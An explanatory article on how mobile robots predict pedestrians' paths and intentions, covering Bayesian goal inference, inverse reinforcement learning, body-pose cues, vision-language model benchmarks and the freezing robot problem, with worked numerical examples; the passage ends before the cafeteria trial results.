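# How robots infer human intentions to move safely among people, and where inference fails

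## What does a robot need to know about the people around it?

Social navigation is robot movement that aims to reach a goal while keeping nearby people safe and comfortable and following local custom. Delivery robots on pavements, robotic hospital carts and museum guide robots all need it. People rarely announce where they are going, so the robot's software has to estimate this from how they move and choose a path based on the estimate.

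A corridor is the simplest case. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, built one in a laboratory, 2 m wide and 5.8 m long. In the first of two studies, 45 people walked back and forth along it, meeting a slim wheeled robot head-on at every crossing. The robot's nominal speed was 0.33 m/s. The time to collision is how long it would take two bodies to touch if both kept their present velocity. Suppose the person walks at 1.2 m/s, an ordinary indoor pace, and 4.6 m separate the two bodies. The gap shrinks by 1.53 m each second, so the time to collision is 4.6 ÷ 1.53 = 3.0 seconds.

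Time to collision depends on speed as well as distance. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) tested two robot speeds with volunteers in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*. At the faster speed, 2.8 m/s, the same 4.6 m would close in 1.15 seconds. Sideways position matters too. If we draw each body as a disc, the time to collision is the smallest positive t at which |p + vt| = R, where p is the position of one body relative to the other, v is their relative velocity and R is the sum of the two radii. Often no such t exists, and the time to collision is then infinite. For example, a person half a metre wide and a robot a third of a metre wide, moving along parallel lines half a metre apart, will miss each other by about 8 cm, which few people would call a good pass.

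### The cycle from sensing to movement

A robot can revise its plan many times in three seconds. Each time, it detects and tracks the people around it, predicts what they will do, plans its response and moves.

Detection means finding people in the sensor data. Jafari and colleagues used a robot with a depth camera, which provided the pedestrian's relative position and velocity 15 times a second, and a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), which covered the camera's blind spots 10 times a second. Goyal and colleagues' robot did not have to detect people itself, because a motion-capture system located a helmet with markers that each participant wore. Their results therefore apply to prediction and planning, but don't show whether a robot in a real building would have seen the person in time.

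Tracking joins successive detections of a person into one path, which gives the person's speed and heading. Prediction extends that path into the future. The simplest method, which Goyal and colleagues used, assumes constant velocity, meaning that the person keeps moving in the same direction at the same speed.

They used model predictive control, which means planning a short way ahead, carrying out the first step, then planning again with new observations. Twenty times a second, their software simulated 250 candidate movements, each made up of ten 0.3-second steps, and steered towards those with low penalties. Between one plan and the next, the robot moved less than 2 cm and our pedestrian about 6 cm, so the robot did not act on a bad forecast for long. However, the plan reached only three seconds ahead, and the collision in the example above has just come within that range.

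A robot's cost function reflects its designer's priorities. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) added up penalties for distance from the robot's goal, intruding on anyone's personal space and leaving the permitted area. Someone has to choose a weight for each penalty, and together the weights determine how close to a person the robot will go to make faster progress.

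The robot has to keep replanning because it cannot observe everything that determines how people will move. Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues (2021) formalize this problem in the preprint of *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation*. Everyone in the space, including the robot, looks for a path that limits the sum of a private cost, such as time or effort, and a weighted social cost, which depends on what the others are about to do. Each can see where the others are but not their goals, costs or weights, so everyone has to predict, and plan again when the prediction fails. They separate this local problem from global planning, which finds a route through the building on a map and mostly assumes that nothing moves.

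### Trajectory, intention and acceptance

Knowing what a pedestrian will do can mean knowing several different things. A trajectory is a sequence of positions over time, either observed or predicted, such as 0.48 m further down the corridor every 0.4 seconds. An intention is what the person is trying to do, which here mostly means where they are heading and how they plan to pass others. One trajectory can fit several intentions. Someone walking down the middle of a corridor may be about to pass to the left of the robot, pass to its right, or go through a door halfway along.

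In a corridor, the side on which a person intends to pass seems to matter more than their destination. Goyal and colleagues compared robot movements that made the robot's destination clear with movements that made its passing side clear. Both parties were going to the far end, so showing the destination added little information. Participants rated the destination-based robot least competent of the five versions and changed speed most abruptly around it. The best-rated versions adapted to the side the person seemed to prefer. The study tested what people could infer from a robot's movements, but a robot interpreting a person's movements in the same corridor also gains more from knowing the passing side than the destination.

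The robot also needs to know how close the person would let it come, how fast they would let it move, and whether they would accept being made to wait. It can predict a person's path correctly without knowing any of this. In the pass with 8 cm to spare, suppose the robot correctly predicted that the person would walk straight on at 1.2 m/s. She may not have noticed the robot, or she may have tensed up and decided to use another corridor the next day, and the recorded positions would be the same in both cases.

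Stratton and colleagues found something like this gap in a study of 80 people. Working in pairs, participants built block towers in a square space 3.5 m on a side while a robot drove among them, using a different way of predicting people in each of five trials. More accurate forecasts went with smoother walking, but the study found no significant relation between accuracy and reported discomfort. People walked most smoothly of all around a robot whose software ignored them completely. They also found that robot more uncomfortable than one that used a neural network trained on recorded pedestrians. A researcher with only the smoothness figures would have picked the wrong robot. (The robots never exceeded 0.3 m/s, and a link between forecast error and discomfort might well appear at higher speeds.)

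Jafari and colleagues tested whether software could instead estimate acceptance from the geometry of the encounter. A hidden operator drove a robot past 32 volunteers in a corridor 3.2 m wide, at 1.4 or 2.8 m/s, and the volunteers rated each pass from 1 (most dangerous) to 5 (most comfortable). The average rating was 4.04 at the lower speed and 3.56 at the higher. Of six measurements, the lowest time to collision during the pass tracked comfort most closely, with a correlation of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by minimum distance (0.22) and speed (0.21). *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) reports a similar list: time to collision, minimum distance and smoothness. In that study, walkers disliked the fast robot's speed but still rated the encounter as a whole fairly highly, so even acceptance has more than one component.

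These correlations are real but modest. When Jafari and colleagues combined all six measurements into a yes-or-no estimate of comfort, it was right in 96 of 145 passes, on the same data they had used to build it. Participants had rated 95 of those passes comfortable, so a rule that always answered "comfortable" would have done almost as well. Unlike that rule, the estimate caught 32 of the 50 uncomfortable passes, but it also wrongly flagged 31 comfortable ones. It also used data from the whole encounter, which a robot would not have when deciding how to act.

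For now, the dependable way to find out whether people are comfortable around a robot is to ask them. In *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023) explain that researchers can count collisions and damage but have to measure comfort through people's reactions. They also point out that acceptable behavior depends on the robot's task. A hospital robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor may cut in front of people where a robot delivering mail may not.

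### Scoring a forecast

Trajectory predictions are easier to check than predictions about intentions or acceptance, because the person's actual path is visible a few seconds later. Researchers can hide the end of a recording, predict it, and measure how far the forecast was off. The two most common measures are average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE). ADE is the mean distance between predicted and actual positions over the forecast period. FDE is the distance between them at the end of that period.

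For example, a four-step forecast might keep a pedestrian on the centre line of the corridor when she actually drifts to her right, so that she is 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.7 m away from the predicted points. The ADE is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.7) ÷ 4 = 0.35 m, and the FDE is 0.7 m. A second forecast might predict the drift correctly but underestimate her pace, so that she is ahead of the predicted points by the same four distances. Its ADE and FDE are the same as the first forecast's, but only the second forecast would have helped the robot choose which side to take.

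Real tests are longer. In the standard protocol, which *Intention Enhanced Diffusion Model for Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2025) follows, the software receives 3.2 seconds of walking (8 positions) and predicts the next 4.8 seconds (12 positions). Stratton and colleagues used the same intervals with their tower-builders. The constant-velocity forecast missed by an average of 0.93 m at their site in Toulouse and 1.15 m at the one in Michigan, which is a lot in a space 3.5 m across. They also found that forecasts with equal ADE differed widely in their speed and direction errors. If a forecast underestimates a person's speed, the robot may pull out in front of someone who arrives sooner than predicted.

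### Hall's distance zones

Designers who need a numerical limit on how close a robot can come to people have often borrowed one from the American anthropologist Edward T. Hall. In *The Hidden Dimension*, Hall (1966) coined the word proxemics, which now refers to the study of the distances people keep from one another and what those distances mean. He sorted the distances into four zones.

| Zone | Hall's limits | In metres, roughly | Typical use |
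| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intimate | up to 18 inches | up to 0.45 | comforting, embracing, whispering |
| Personal | 1.5 to 4 feet | 0.45 to 1.2 | conversation on personal matters |
| Social | 4 to 12 feet | 1.2 to 3.7 | impersonal business, casual gatherings |
| Public | 12 feet and beyond | over 3.7 | speeches and public occasions |

Hall's method was informal. He talked to a colleague, the linguist George Trager, from various distances, and the two noted where the voice changed. This gave eight distances, which Hall cut to four after watching people in social situations. He based his descriptions on observations of and interviews with healthy middle-class adults, mainly natives of the north-eastern seaboard of the United States, many of them in business and the professions. He called the result a first approximation and warned that it did not represent human behaviour in general, or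 even American behaviour; he thought people from southern Europe, for example, kept very different distances. Most of his examples also concern people talking to each other, which is quite different from a stranger walking past a robot.

Roboticists have kept the numbers from proxemics more faithfully than the warnings that came with them. Francis and colleagues draw the 0.45 m and 1.2 m limits as circles around a person, though they call proxemics a controversial field and let the circles shrink in a lift. The circles also have to shrink in a 2 m corridor. Even if a person half a metre wide and a robot a third of a metre wide both scrape along the walls, the gap between them is only 1.17 m, which is inside personal distance. A planner that treated 1.2 m as a hard boundary would never let them pass.

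### Few written rules

*Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues, 2019) counts predicting people's movement as a key task for both self-driving cars and service robots. On a road, lanes, signals and rights of way help a car's software by narrowing down what a driver will do next. The published version of *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2023) describes movement among pedestrians as "practically rule-free", governed only by social conventions that vary from place to place. In this respect, a corridor or a pavement is harder for a robot than a road.

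A robot needs to know local conventions, such as which side people pass on. Francis and colleagues note that neither left nor right is better in itself, as long as both parties follow the same habit. A robot can't work out by optimisation which habit people follow in a given building, so it must have the convention built in or learn it from the people there. Where the convention is weak, two people walking towards each other can still dodge to the same side.

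The first robots to work among the public navigated as if people were obstacles that do not react. RHINO guided visitors around a museum in Bonn in 1997, and MINERVA did the same in Washington in 1998. Together they served thousands of requests over several weeks. Mavrogiannis and colleagues judge that treating people this way worked well enough for avoiding collisions but tended to make the robots unpleasant to be around. Later researchers modelled the uncertainty in each person's movement, and then how robots and pedestrians influence each other.

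Research on socially aware robot navigation has grown quickly. *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos et al., 2023) connects this growth with the spread of delivery and assistive robots. People on a public pavement have not agreed to take part in a study, and a wrong guess about their intentions can lead to an incident. The survey lists four properties of a socially aware robot: it puts people's safety first, disturbs them little, shows where it is going, and resolves conflicts in a socially acceptable way, even at the expense of its own task if necessary. The last property requires understanding human intentions. The survey reports that most existing research concentrates on the other three because intentions depend on context and are hard to predict.

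## How can a robot infer where a person is going?

A robot's sensors can't detect a person's destination, but the destination affects which way she walks, so the robot can infer it from her steps. The software starts with a list of possible destinations. For each one, it works out how a person going there would probably walk and compares this with how she actually walked. In *Goal-Directed Pedestrian Prediction*, Rehder and Kloeden (2015) describe this as converting a prediction problem into a planning problem. The software forecasts a person's path by planning routes to the places she might be going.

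Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, does the comparing:

P(goal | steps) ∝ P(steps | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how likely the goal was before the person moved. P(steps | goal) is how likely her steps would be if that were her goal, and it requires a model of how people walk. A model in which everyone takes the shortest route would be too strict, because a single sidestep would rule out the true goal for good. The usual choice is the noisy-rational model, which is the assumption that people usually choose actions that serve their goal and choose worse actions with lower probability. In a simple version for walking,

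P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−β × extra distance)

where the extra distance is how much longer the trip becomes if the person takes this step instead of the best one. The rationality parameter β (beta) expresses how reliably a person picks the better action. At β = 0 people step at random, and at very high β they hardly ever leave the shortest route.

### Two exits

Suppose a lobby has two exits, A straight ahead and B off to the left, and people use them equally often. A step towards A adds nothing to a person's walk if she is going to A and 0.5 m if she is going to B. For a step towards B, these distances are swapped. (With 0.7 m steps and distant exits, this means the exits are about 73° apart.) Let β be 2 per metre.

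If her goal is A, a straight step has weight exp(0) = 1 and a left step has weight exp(−2 × 0.5) = exp(−1) = 0.37. Dividing each by their sum gives a 73% chance of stepping straight and a 27% chance of stepping left. If her goal is B, the two percentages swap. A straight step is therefore 0.73 ÷ 0.27 = 2.72 times as likely from someone going to A, and this number is e. Each straight step multiplies the odds for A by e:

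| Straight steps seen | Odds, A to B | Probability of A | Probability of A if a noticeboard is also on the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 42% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 47% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95% | 49% |

A person walking at 1.2 m/s takes three steps in 1.75 seconds. In the corridor encounter described earlier, the collision is three seconds away, so a robot that needed those three steps to reach 95% certainty would have 1.25 seconds left.

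The answer depends on the starting probability and on β, which the robot usually doesn't learn by watching this person. If nine people in ten leave by B, three straight steps raise the probability of A from 10% to only 69%. A designer sets β or fits it to recordings, though some software estimates it while watching. If A and B start out equally likely, the same three steps raise the probability of A to 56%, 62% and 68% with β = 0.5, and to 88%, 98% and 99.8% with β = 4.

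The layout of the room also matters, because neighbouring doors are hard to tell apart until the person is nearly there. If the exits were only 20° apart, a straight step would add just 4 cm to the route of someone going to B, and the robot would need to observe 35 steps, or about 24 m, to reach 95% confidence at β = 2. In practice it would need fewer, because the angle between the exits widens as the person approaches.

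### A destination missing from the list

Suppose the same person is instead walking to a noticeboard in front of exit A. She takes the same three steps, so the software again calculates a 95% probability for A. She then stops to read in a spot where the software predicted she would keep walking.

The arithmetic was correct, but Bayes' rule divides 100% of the probability among the goals on the list even if none of them is right. The last column of the table shows the result if the noticeboard had been on the list with the same starting probability as each exit. After three steps, A and the noticeboard would each have 49%. This fits the evidence, because people going to either place walk identically until one of them stops.

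This fault is called misspecification, which means that the model's possible explanations do not include the true one. Watching for longer makes the error worse, and after five straight steps the robot's estimate for A would be above 99%. Checking how well her steps fit the model would not reveal the error here, since they fit exit A perfectly.

A designer can hedge by adding an entry for "anywhere else", under which straight and left steps are equally likely. If all three entries start out equally likely, the estimate for A after three steps is 73% instead of 95%. The robot still rates A most likely, though she isn't going there.

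The list usually comes from a map or from past behaviour. For example, Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe a system that extracted common patterns of movement from a crowded environment and used them to predict people's movements as they walked. A list drawn from recordings would also miss our noticeboard if someone put it up after the recordings were made.

### Learning the cost from behaviour

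In the lobby, distance was the only cost. Real walkers also slow down for corners, keep away from walls and go round each other. Inverse reinforcement learning is a way of inferring the reward or cost that observed behaviour appears to serve.

It starts with features, which are measurable properties of a path. In *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016) used five physical ones:

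- travel time
- squared acceleration, added up along the path
- squared speed, added up in the same way
- closeness to other people (one divided by the squared distance)
- closeness to walls and other obstacles, on the same formula

Each feature f has a weight w, the cost of a path is the weighted sum, and cheaper paths are exponentially more likely:

P(path) ∝ exp(−(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … ))

This is the same noisy-rational model, with a general cost in place of extra distance. It has no separate β because doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β.

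The designer chooses the features, and the software finds their weights. It starts with some set of weights, uses them to predict paths, and compares the average feature values of those paths with the averages in the recordings. If the simulated walkers pass closer to each other than the real ones did, the software raises the weight on closeness. It repeats these steps until the averages match.

Many different probability distributions have the same averages, so matching the averages isn't enough to pick one. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) chooses the matching distribution with the highest entropy, which is the most spread out and so adds no preference beyond what the averages require. This distribution always has the exponential form given above. Its weights also make the recorded paths as probable as that formula allows.

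Suppose, for example, that the shortest route across a hall passes close to a man on a bench, a second route avoids him but is 1 m longer, and 80% of recorded walkers take the longer one. The odds are 4 to 1, so the penalty for passing close must exceed the penalty for the extra metre by ln 4, or 1.39. If each metre of walking has a weight of 2, passing close has a weight of 3.39, the same penalty as walking about 1.7 m.

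However, weights of 1 and 2.39 would fit this hall equally well. In a hall where the detour is 3 m, the first pair predicts that 7% of people will take it, and the second predicts 35%. Recordings from a single place can therefore produce good forecasts there but poor ones elsewhere, which is a reason to record people in varied places.

### Predicting pedestrians and steering a wheelchair

Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009) applied the method to people on foot in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*. They assumed that people act efficiently to reach their destinations, and learned how strongly people avoid different features of their surroundings. Because the model relies on these features instead of particular spots on the floor, it can still make predictions after someone moves the furniture, or in another building, unlike a table of where people usually walk. The robot then planned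 paths that balanced its travel time against disruption to pedestrians.

A learned cost also helps a robot infer a person's destination. Following the 2008 paper, Kretzschmar and colleagues give a rule in which the probability of a destination, given the path so far, is proportional to its prior probability times a ratio. The numerator sums exp(−cost) over all paths to the destination from the person's current position, and the denominator sums it over all paths from her starting point. The ratio is high if her steps have brought her nearer to the destination in terms of cost. The cost of the path already walked is the same for every destination, so it cancels out. The two-exit calculation is a simple case of this rule.

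The model's main addition is a single forecast of the paths of all the pedestrians and the robot, because each person's path depends on the others'. The model must also handle the choice of passing side separately from the details of the path, because averaging a path on the left with a path on the right would lead to a collision. It gives each combination of passing sides its own probability, using features such as which side people prefer and whether anyone would have to walk through a group.

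The data came from two sets of recordings. In one, four people walked around an 11 by 8 m area for an hour. They stopped at numbered positions to read and memorize newspaper articles, then all moved on at a signal, so they kept getting in each other's way. The other set covered 12 minutes at a hotel entrance. On recordings held back from training, the model's forecasts were closer to the real paths than those of three alternatives, including the well-known social force model, in which targets attract simulated walkers and obstacles repel them.

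The researchers also showed animated paths to ten people and asked which were human. The participants judged 79% of the real paths to be human, along with 68% of the model's paths and 35% of the social force model's. This is good evidence that the model's paths look realistic, although a robot following a path that looks human on a screen may not feel comfortable to someone standing next to it.

Finally, the model drove a robotic wheelchair that replanned five times a second. In one run, an obstacle stood in the middle of a corridor and a pedestrian came the other way. The software forecast that the two would pass the obstacle on opposite sides, but the pedestrian kept heading for the side forecast for the wheelchair. The software updated its forecast, and the wheelchair took the other side. Otherwise, the two could have ended up in what Mavrogiannis and colleagues call a "reciprocal dance",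 in which the robot's wrong prediction surprises the person, who then reacts unpredictably.

The researchers gave the software the pedestrians' destinations in both the comparison of forecasts and the wheelchair runs. The experiments therefore don't test the rule for inferring a destination, though they do support the learned cost as a description of how people get there.

The model also assumes that people cooperate, moving so that everyone can reach their targets as comfortably as possible. Kretzschmar and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable in an office but say it would not hold in an evacuation.

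More recent work relies less on explicit rules. In *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025) learn a reward map from people's trajectories and the shape of the surroundings. They argue that hand-written rules cannot cover every interaction between people, robots and places. However, a learned map is harder to inspect than five named weights.

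### What the learned cost means

A learned cost function summarises the trade-offs that reproduce the recorded behaviour. It is useful for prediction because people tend to make similar trade-offs in similar places, but the method doesn't justify reading it as a record of what people want.

If people leaving a hotel at checkout time squeeze past each other at 40 cm, the fitted penalty for closeness will be low, whether they didn't mind or hated it and had a train to catch. If walkers curve round a wet patch on the floor and no feature records wetness, the fit may attribute the detour to something else nearby, such as a wall. A penalty learned from people passing each other is also weak evidence of how close they would let a robot come.

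A designer must also decide whose behaviour the robot should copy. Kretzschmar and colleagues note that imitating pedestrians is not always desirable, and offer a second option in which the software learns from a person driving the robot by remote control. The resulting cost function describes how this operator thinks a robot should drive. That may be closer to what a designer needs, but it reflects one person's opinion of polite driving, without input from the people the robot passed.

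### Body pose, gaze and surroundings

So far, we have treated each person as a moving point, but body orientation can also show where someone is going. In *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations*, Bao, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out that people may turn their heads and shoulders before they change direction. A robot that can see these movements can anticipate a turn before the person's path changes.

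In the two-exit calculation, such a cue multiplies the odds by one more factor. Suppose the person has taken two straight steps, so the odds for A are 7.4, and then turns her head to the left. If people going to B do this three times as often as people going to A, the odds for A fall to 2.5 and the probability of A falls from 88% to 71%. People also turn their heads towards friends, noises and shop windows. The more often they do, the closer the factor gets to one and the less a head turn changes the odds.

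Bao and colleagues built iCrowdNav, a system that uses a robot's cameras to estimate the 3D positions of 17 joints on each pedestrian and learns which joints matter. It also uses the cameras to build an overhead view of the free and occupied space around the robot. Both feed a navigation policy, a network that learned by trial and error in simulation to output speeds and turns. "Intention" here means a pedestrian's tendency to keep straight or turn, which the network represents internally, without a separate step to identify the person's destination.

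They then removed each part in turn. The tests took place in a simulated lobby, hospital corridor and warehouse, with 75 runs per setting, and a run counted as a success if the robot hit nothing. These are the results at the higher crowd density, 0.2 people per square metre:

| Simulated place | Success, full system | Success without pose | Success without the view from above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
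| Lobby, 7 m wide | 91% | 85% | 83% |
| Hospital corridor, 4 m wide | 84% | 80% | 77% |
| Warehouse, 2.5 m wide | 80% | 75% | 73% |

A gap of five percentage points is only about four runs in 75, so any single comparison is weak evidence. But the full system did best in all three places at both crowd densities. Removing the view from above consistently reduced successes more than removing pose did, while removing pose added more time within 0.8 m of people. In the lobby, that time rose from 1.42 to 2.04 seconds per successful run without pose. Surroundings seem to matter more for avoiding collisions, and pose more for keeping out of people's way.

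I would be cautious about crediting the improvement to glances and shoulder turns, though.

The simulated pedestrians had walking animations and moved towards random targets according to the social force model. They may have faced the way they were already moving, without first looking where they were about to turn as a real person does. The pose module may therefore have helped by showing current heading and stride more clearly than a moving point does.

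The system also worked outside simulation, in an outdoor gym, a subway station and a shopping mall, where it completed a 109 m run at an average of 0.76 m/s. These demonstrations included no pose-free version for comparison. Bao and colleagues say intentions remain hard to infer when people block one another from the camera's view.

In *HUMAIN*, Song, Le and colleagues (2026) tested body pose on recordings of real people. Tracking skeletons takes more computing power than many robots carry, so they trained two networks. The larger one, the teacher, received camera images together with each person's position, facing direction and 30 body points. The smaller one, the student, received only the images and the robot's goal, and learned to reproduce both the teacher's internal representation and the paths that human operators had driven. The researchers hoped the student would pick up what the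 teacher had learned from the skeleton data.

The student's proposed paths had an ADE of 0.578 m over three seconds, measured against the path a human operator chose. The best of four other systems had an ADE of 0.753 m. A student whose teacher had no skeleton data had an ADE of 0.585 m, so pose accounted for only 0.7 cm of the 17.5 cm improvement. Heading error was very slightly worse with pose than without. Song and colleagues call the differences modest. They attribute much of the gain in final position to giving the robot its goal as coordinates, whereas three of the other systems had only a picture of the goal.

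Pose may still be useful, because the student received no skeleton data while driving. The experiment measured how much knowledge of pose carries over from one network to another. HUMAIN's overall score is therefore weak evidence for reading intentions from the body. When the researchers also trained the teacher to forecast pedestrians' paths as an extra task, the student's errors grew by 2.8% on average.

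Both papers list gaze among the signals people give, but their systems use the position of the head or the direction the body faces instead of measuring where the eyes point. The difference matters when someone walks straight ahead while looking sideways at a noticeboard.

### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Its training covers a vast range of human situations, so it might recognize that two people are talking or that someone is queuing, which a list of coordinates doesn't reveal. It might also recognize intentions that have little to do with walking. *Lightweight Visual Reasoning for Socially-Aware Robots*, for instance, includes a test question about whether a person is approaching to talk to the robot or waiting for a turn.

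Munje, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested how well such models read walking scenes in *SocialNav-SUB*. They took 60 difficult scenes from recordings of remote-controlled robots on a university campus, each 2.5 seconds long, with an average of 6.65 people. The models received ten frames with numbered pedestrians and a view from above. The 4,968 multiple-choice questions covered where people were (spatial), how they moved (spatiotemporal), and who was reacting to whom (social). The social questions included whether a person or robot was avoiding, overtaking, following, yielding to or not considering the other.

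At least five people answered each question, and they often disagreed, so a model's score is the average share of respondents who gave the same answer as the model. If three out of five people say "avoiding", a model that answers "avoiding" gets 0.6 for that question. The highest possible score was 0.74, which a model would get by always choosing the most popular answer.

| Source of answers | All questions | Spatial | Spatiotemporal | Social |
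| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most popular human answer | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| o4-mini | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Average individual human | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| LLaVa-Next-Video | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

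The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, did slightly better than a typical individual and slightly worse than a set of hand-written rules that used only the pedestrians' positions. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have come out since, so these scores are a poor guide to how a current model would do. The result for the rules will stay relevant for longer. On these questions, a few simple geometric rules reproduced most of the answers that human observers agreed on.

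The averages also obscure the cases that matter most to a robot. When asked what the robot was doing with respect to a person, o4-mini answered "not considering" 84% of the time. This was usually defensible, since most people in a busy scene are irrelevant to the robot's path. It rarely answered "yielding to", and in 57% of the cases where it did, no human respondent had given that answer.

Munje and colleagues then asked whether better scene understanding would lead to better driving. They marked possible next positions on the image and asked each model to pick one. Without help, o4-mini chose the human operator's actual next position 36% of the time. With its own answers about the scene in the prompt, it reached 39%, and with the most popular human answers, 46%. So understanding the scene helped, but even with the humans' reading of it the model disagreed with the operator more often than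 not. (Some of its other choices may have been perfectly acceptable.)

In *STARS*, Tsoi, Munje and colleagues (2026) say that vision-language models struggle with continuous movement, so they return to geometry. Their network learns to compress and reconstruct the relative motion of everyone in a scene, without labels for what people are doing. A simple classifier built on this network performed competitively at naming pedestrians' actions in SocialNav-SUB. *SocialCoAct* (2026) still uses vision-language models and introduces a benchmark of social action for humanoid robots.

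Speed is a separate problem. Munje and colleagues considered the reasoning models they tested, including o4-mini, too demanding to run in real time on a robot. If a model takes two seconds to answer, a pedestrian has already walked 2.4 m. Designers have responded by keeping the model out of the fast control loop. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026), ordinary software first generates paths that account for obstacles and people's movement, a vision-language model chooses among them, and a fast controller follows the chosen path. In *Think When It Matters* (2026), a learned policy controls the robot and queries the model only when people are close. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026), a survey, focuses mainly on how to connect such models to low-level control.

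This division of labour would suit the problem of the missing noticeboard. A vision-language model could scan the lobby once, detect the board and add it to the list of goals, and the Bayesian calculation, which takes almost no time, could run at each step. SocialNav-SUB doesn't show how well this would work, because it has no questions about where a pedestrian is going and its answer key records the judgments of onlookers rather than the pedestrians' own answers.

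## How should a robot move when its own movement changes what people do?

Most of the planners described so far forecast where people will go and then choose a path around them. The robot's own plan has no effect on the forecast, so the software treats people as moving obstacles. This works when there is plenty of space, but in a crowd it can leave the robot with nowhere to go, even if everyone nearby would let it through.

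### The freezing robot problem

Suppose two people walk side by side towards a robot, with their centres 2 m apart, and treat all three bodies as discs with a radius of 0.3 m. The space between the people is 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 m, and the robot needs 0.6 m of it. The software can't know exactly where each person will be, and its uncertainty grows by 0.2 m each second, so it keeps the robot out of a disc of radius 0.3 + 0.2t around each predicted position. The gap that it counts as safe after t seconds is

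1.4 − 0.4t metres

After 2 seconds the predicted gap has shrunk to 0.6 m, the narrowest the robot can fit through. If the robot will meet the pair in 3 seconds, the software predicts a gap of 0.2 m and rejects the path between them. In reality the two would probably step aside a little, and even if they walked straight on, the robot would have 0.8 m to spare.

If walls or other people block the alternative routes, a planner may find no path it counts as safe, even though people nearby would make room. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. The robot then stops or makes a large evasive detour, which may be more dangerous than stopping.

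A more precise forecast solves the problem in this example. Without the uncertainty, the gap stays at 1.4 m and the robot drives through. But if the two people are friends walking 1 m apart, the gap is only 0.4 m. The robot then doesn't fit however good the forecast is, even though each friend would only have to move 10 cm to let it through.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, gives a general version of this argument. Let f_R be the robot's path, f the paths of all the people, and z the observations so far. The planner looks for the path with the lowest expected cost:

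J(f_R) = ∫ c(f_R, f) p(f | z) df

Here c penalises long paths and collisions, and p(f | z) is the forecast. If the planner knew everyone's path exactly, the integral would reduce to the cost of avoiding those particular paths. Even then, each additional person would take up more of the fixed floor area and raise the cost of the best remaining path. Uncertainty raises that cost further by spreading each person's predicted position over more of the floor.

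The problem is that the forecast of people's paths, p(f | z), leaves out the robot's path, f_R. A planner needs to know where people would go for each path the robot might take. Trautman therefore adds the robot to the forecast as one more member of the crowd. He rejects the alternative of forecasting people's paths given the robot's, on the assumption that everyone gives way. That approach treats the robot as able to control the crowd, which he argues would make it obnoxious and potentially dangerous.

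### Forecasting people and robot together

His method, interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a separate forecast for each person and for the robot. Each forecast is a Gaussian process, which here means a probability distribution over smooth paths. The method then multiplies the forecasts together with a factor ψ that penalises closeness:

p(f_R, f | z) ∝ ψ(f_R, f) × p(f_R | z_R) × p(f₁ | z₁) × … × p(fₙ | zₙ)

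For every pair of bodies at every time step, ψ contains a term 1 − α exp(−d²/2h²), where d is the distance between them, h sets the range of the penalty and α sets its strength. With α = 0.99, a combination of paths that puts two bodies in the same place at one time step keeps only 1% of its weight.

Suppose the robot heads for the middle of the gap, 0.5 m from one of the two friends. Considered on her own, she is four times as likely to walk straight on as to move 0.3 m aside. With h = 0.4 m, the term is 0.55 if she walks straight on and 0.87 if she moves. If these distances last for five time steps, the odds of her moving aside are multiplied by (0.87 ÷ 0.55)⁵, or about 10. They change from 4 to 1 against to 2.5 to 1 in favour, and the probability that she makes room rises from 20% to 71%.

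The robot follows its own path in the most probable combination and replans as new observations arrive. Cooperation is therefore only a starting assumption. If the friend keeps walking straight at the robot, the observations gradually outweigh the assumption and the robot goes round her.

### The cafeteria trials

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, reports lunchtime tests of the method in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. A wheeled robot had to cross 6 m of floor between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain, at no more than 0.3 m/s. Overhead cameras tracked the customers, and the planner considered the five people most likely to collide with the robot. In crowds, customers barely noticed the first version, so the team built the robot up to roughly the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat and a tablet for a face.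 They completed 488 runs in about three months.

The non-cooperative planner predicted each person's path, including which food counter they might be heading for, but left out the factor ψ. The basic cooperative planner included ψ but assumed that each person had one known goal. The multi-goal planner included ψ and allowed for several possible goals. An operator followed the robot and stopped it if it came within 1 m of someone and neither the robot nor the person was making progress towards avoiding a collision. These runs counted as unsafe, so the figures below show emergency stops rather than collisions.

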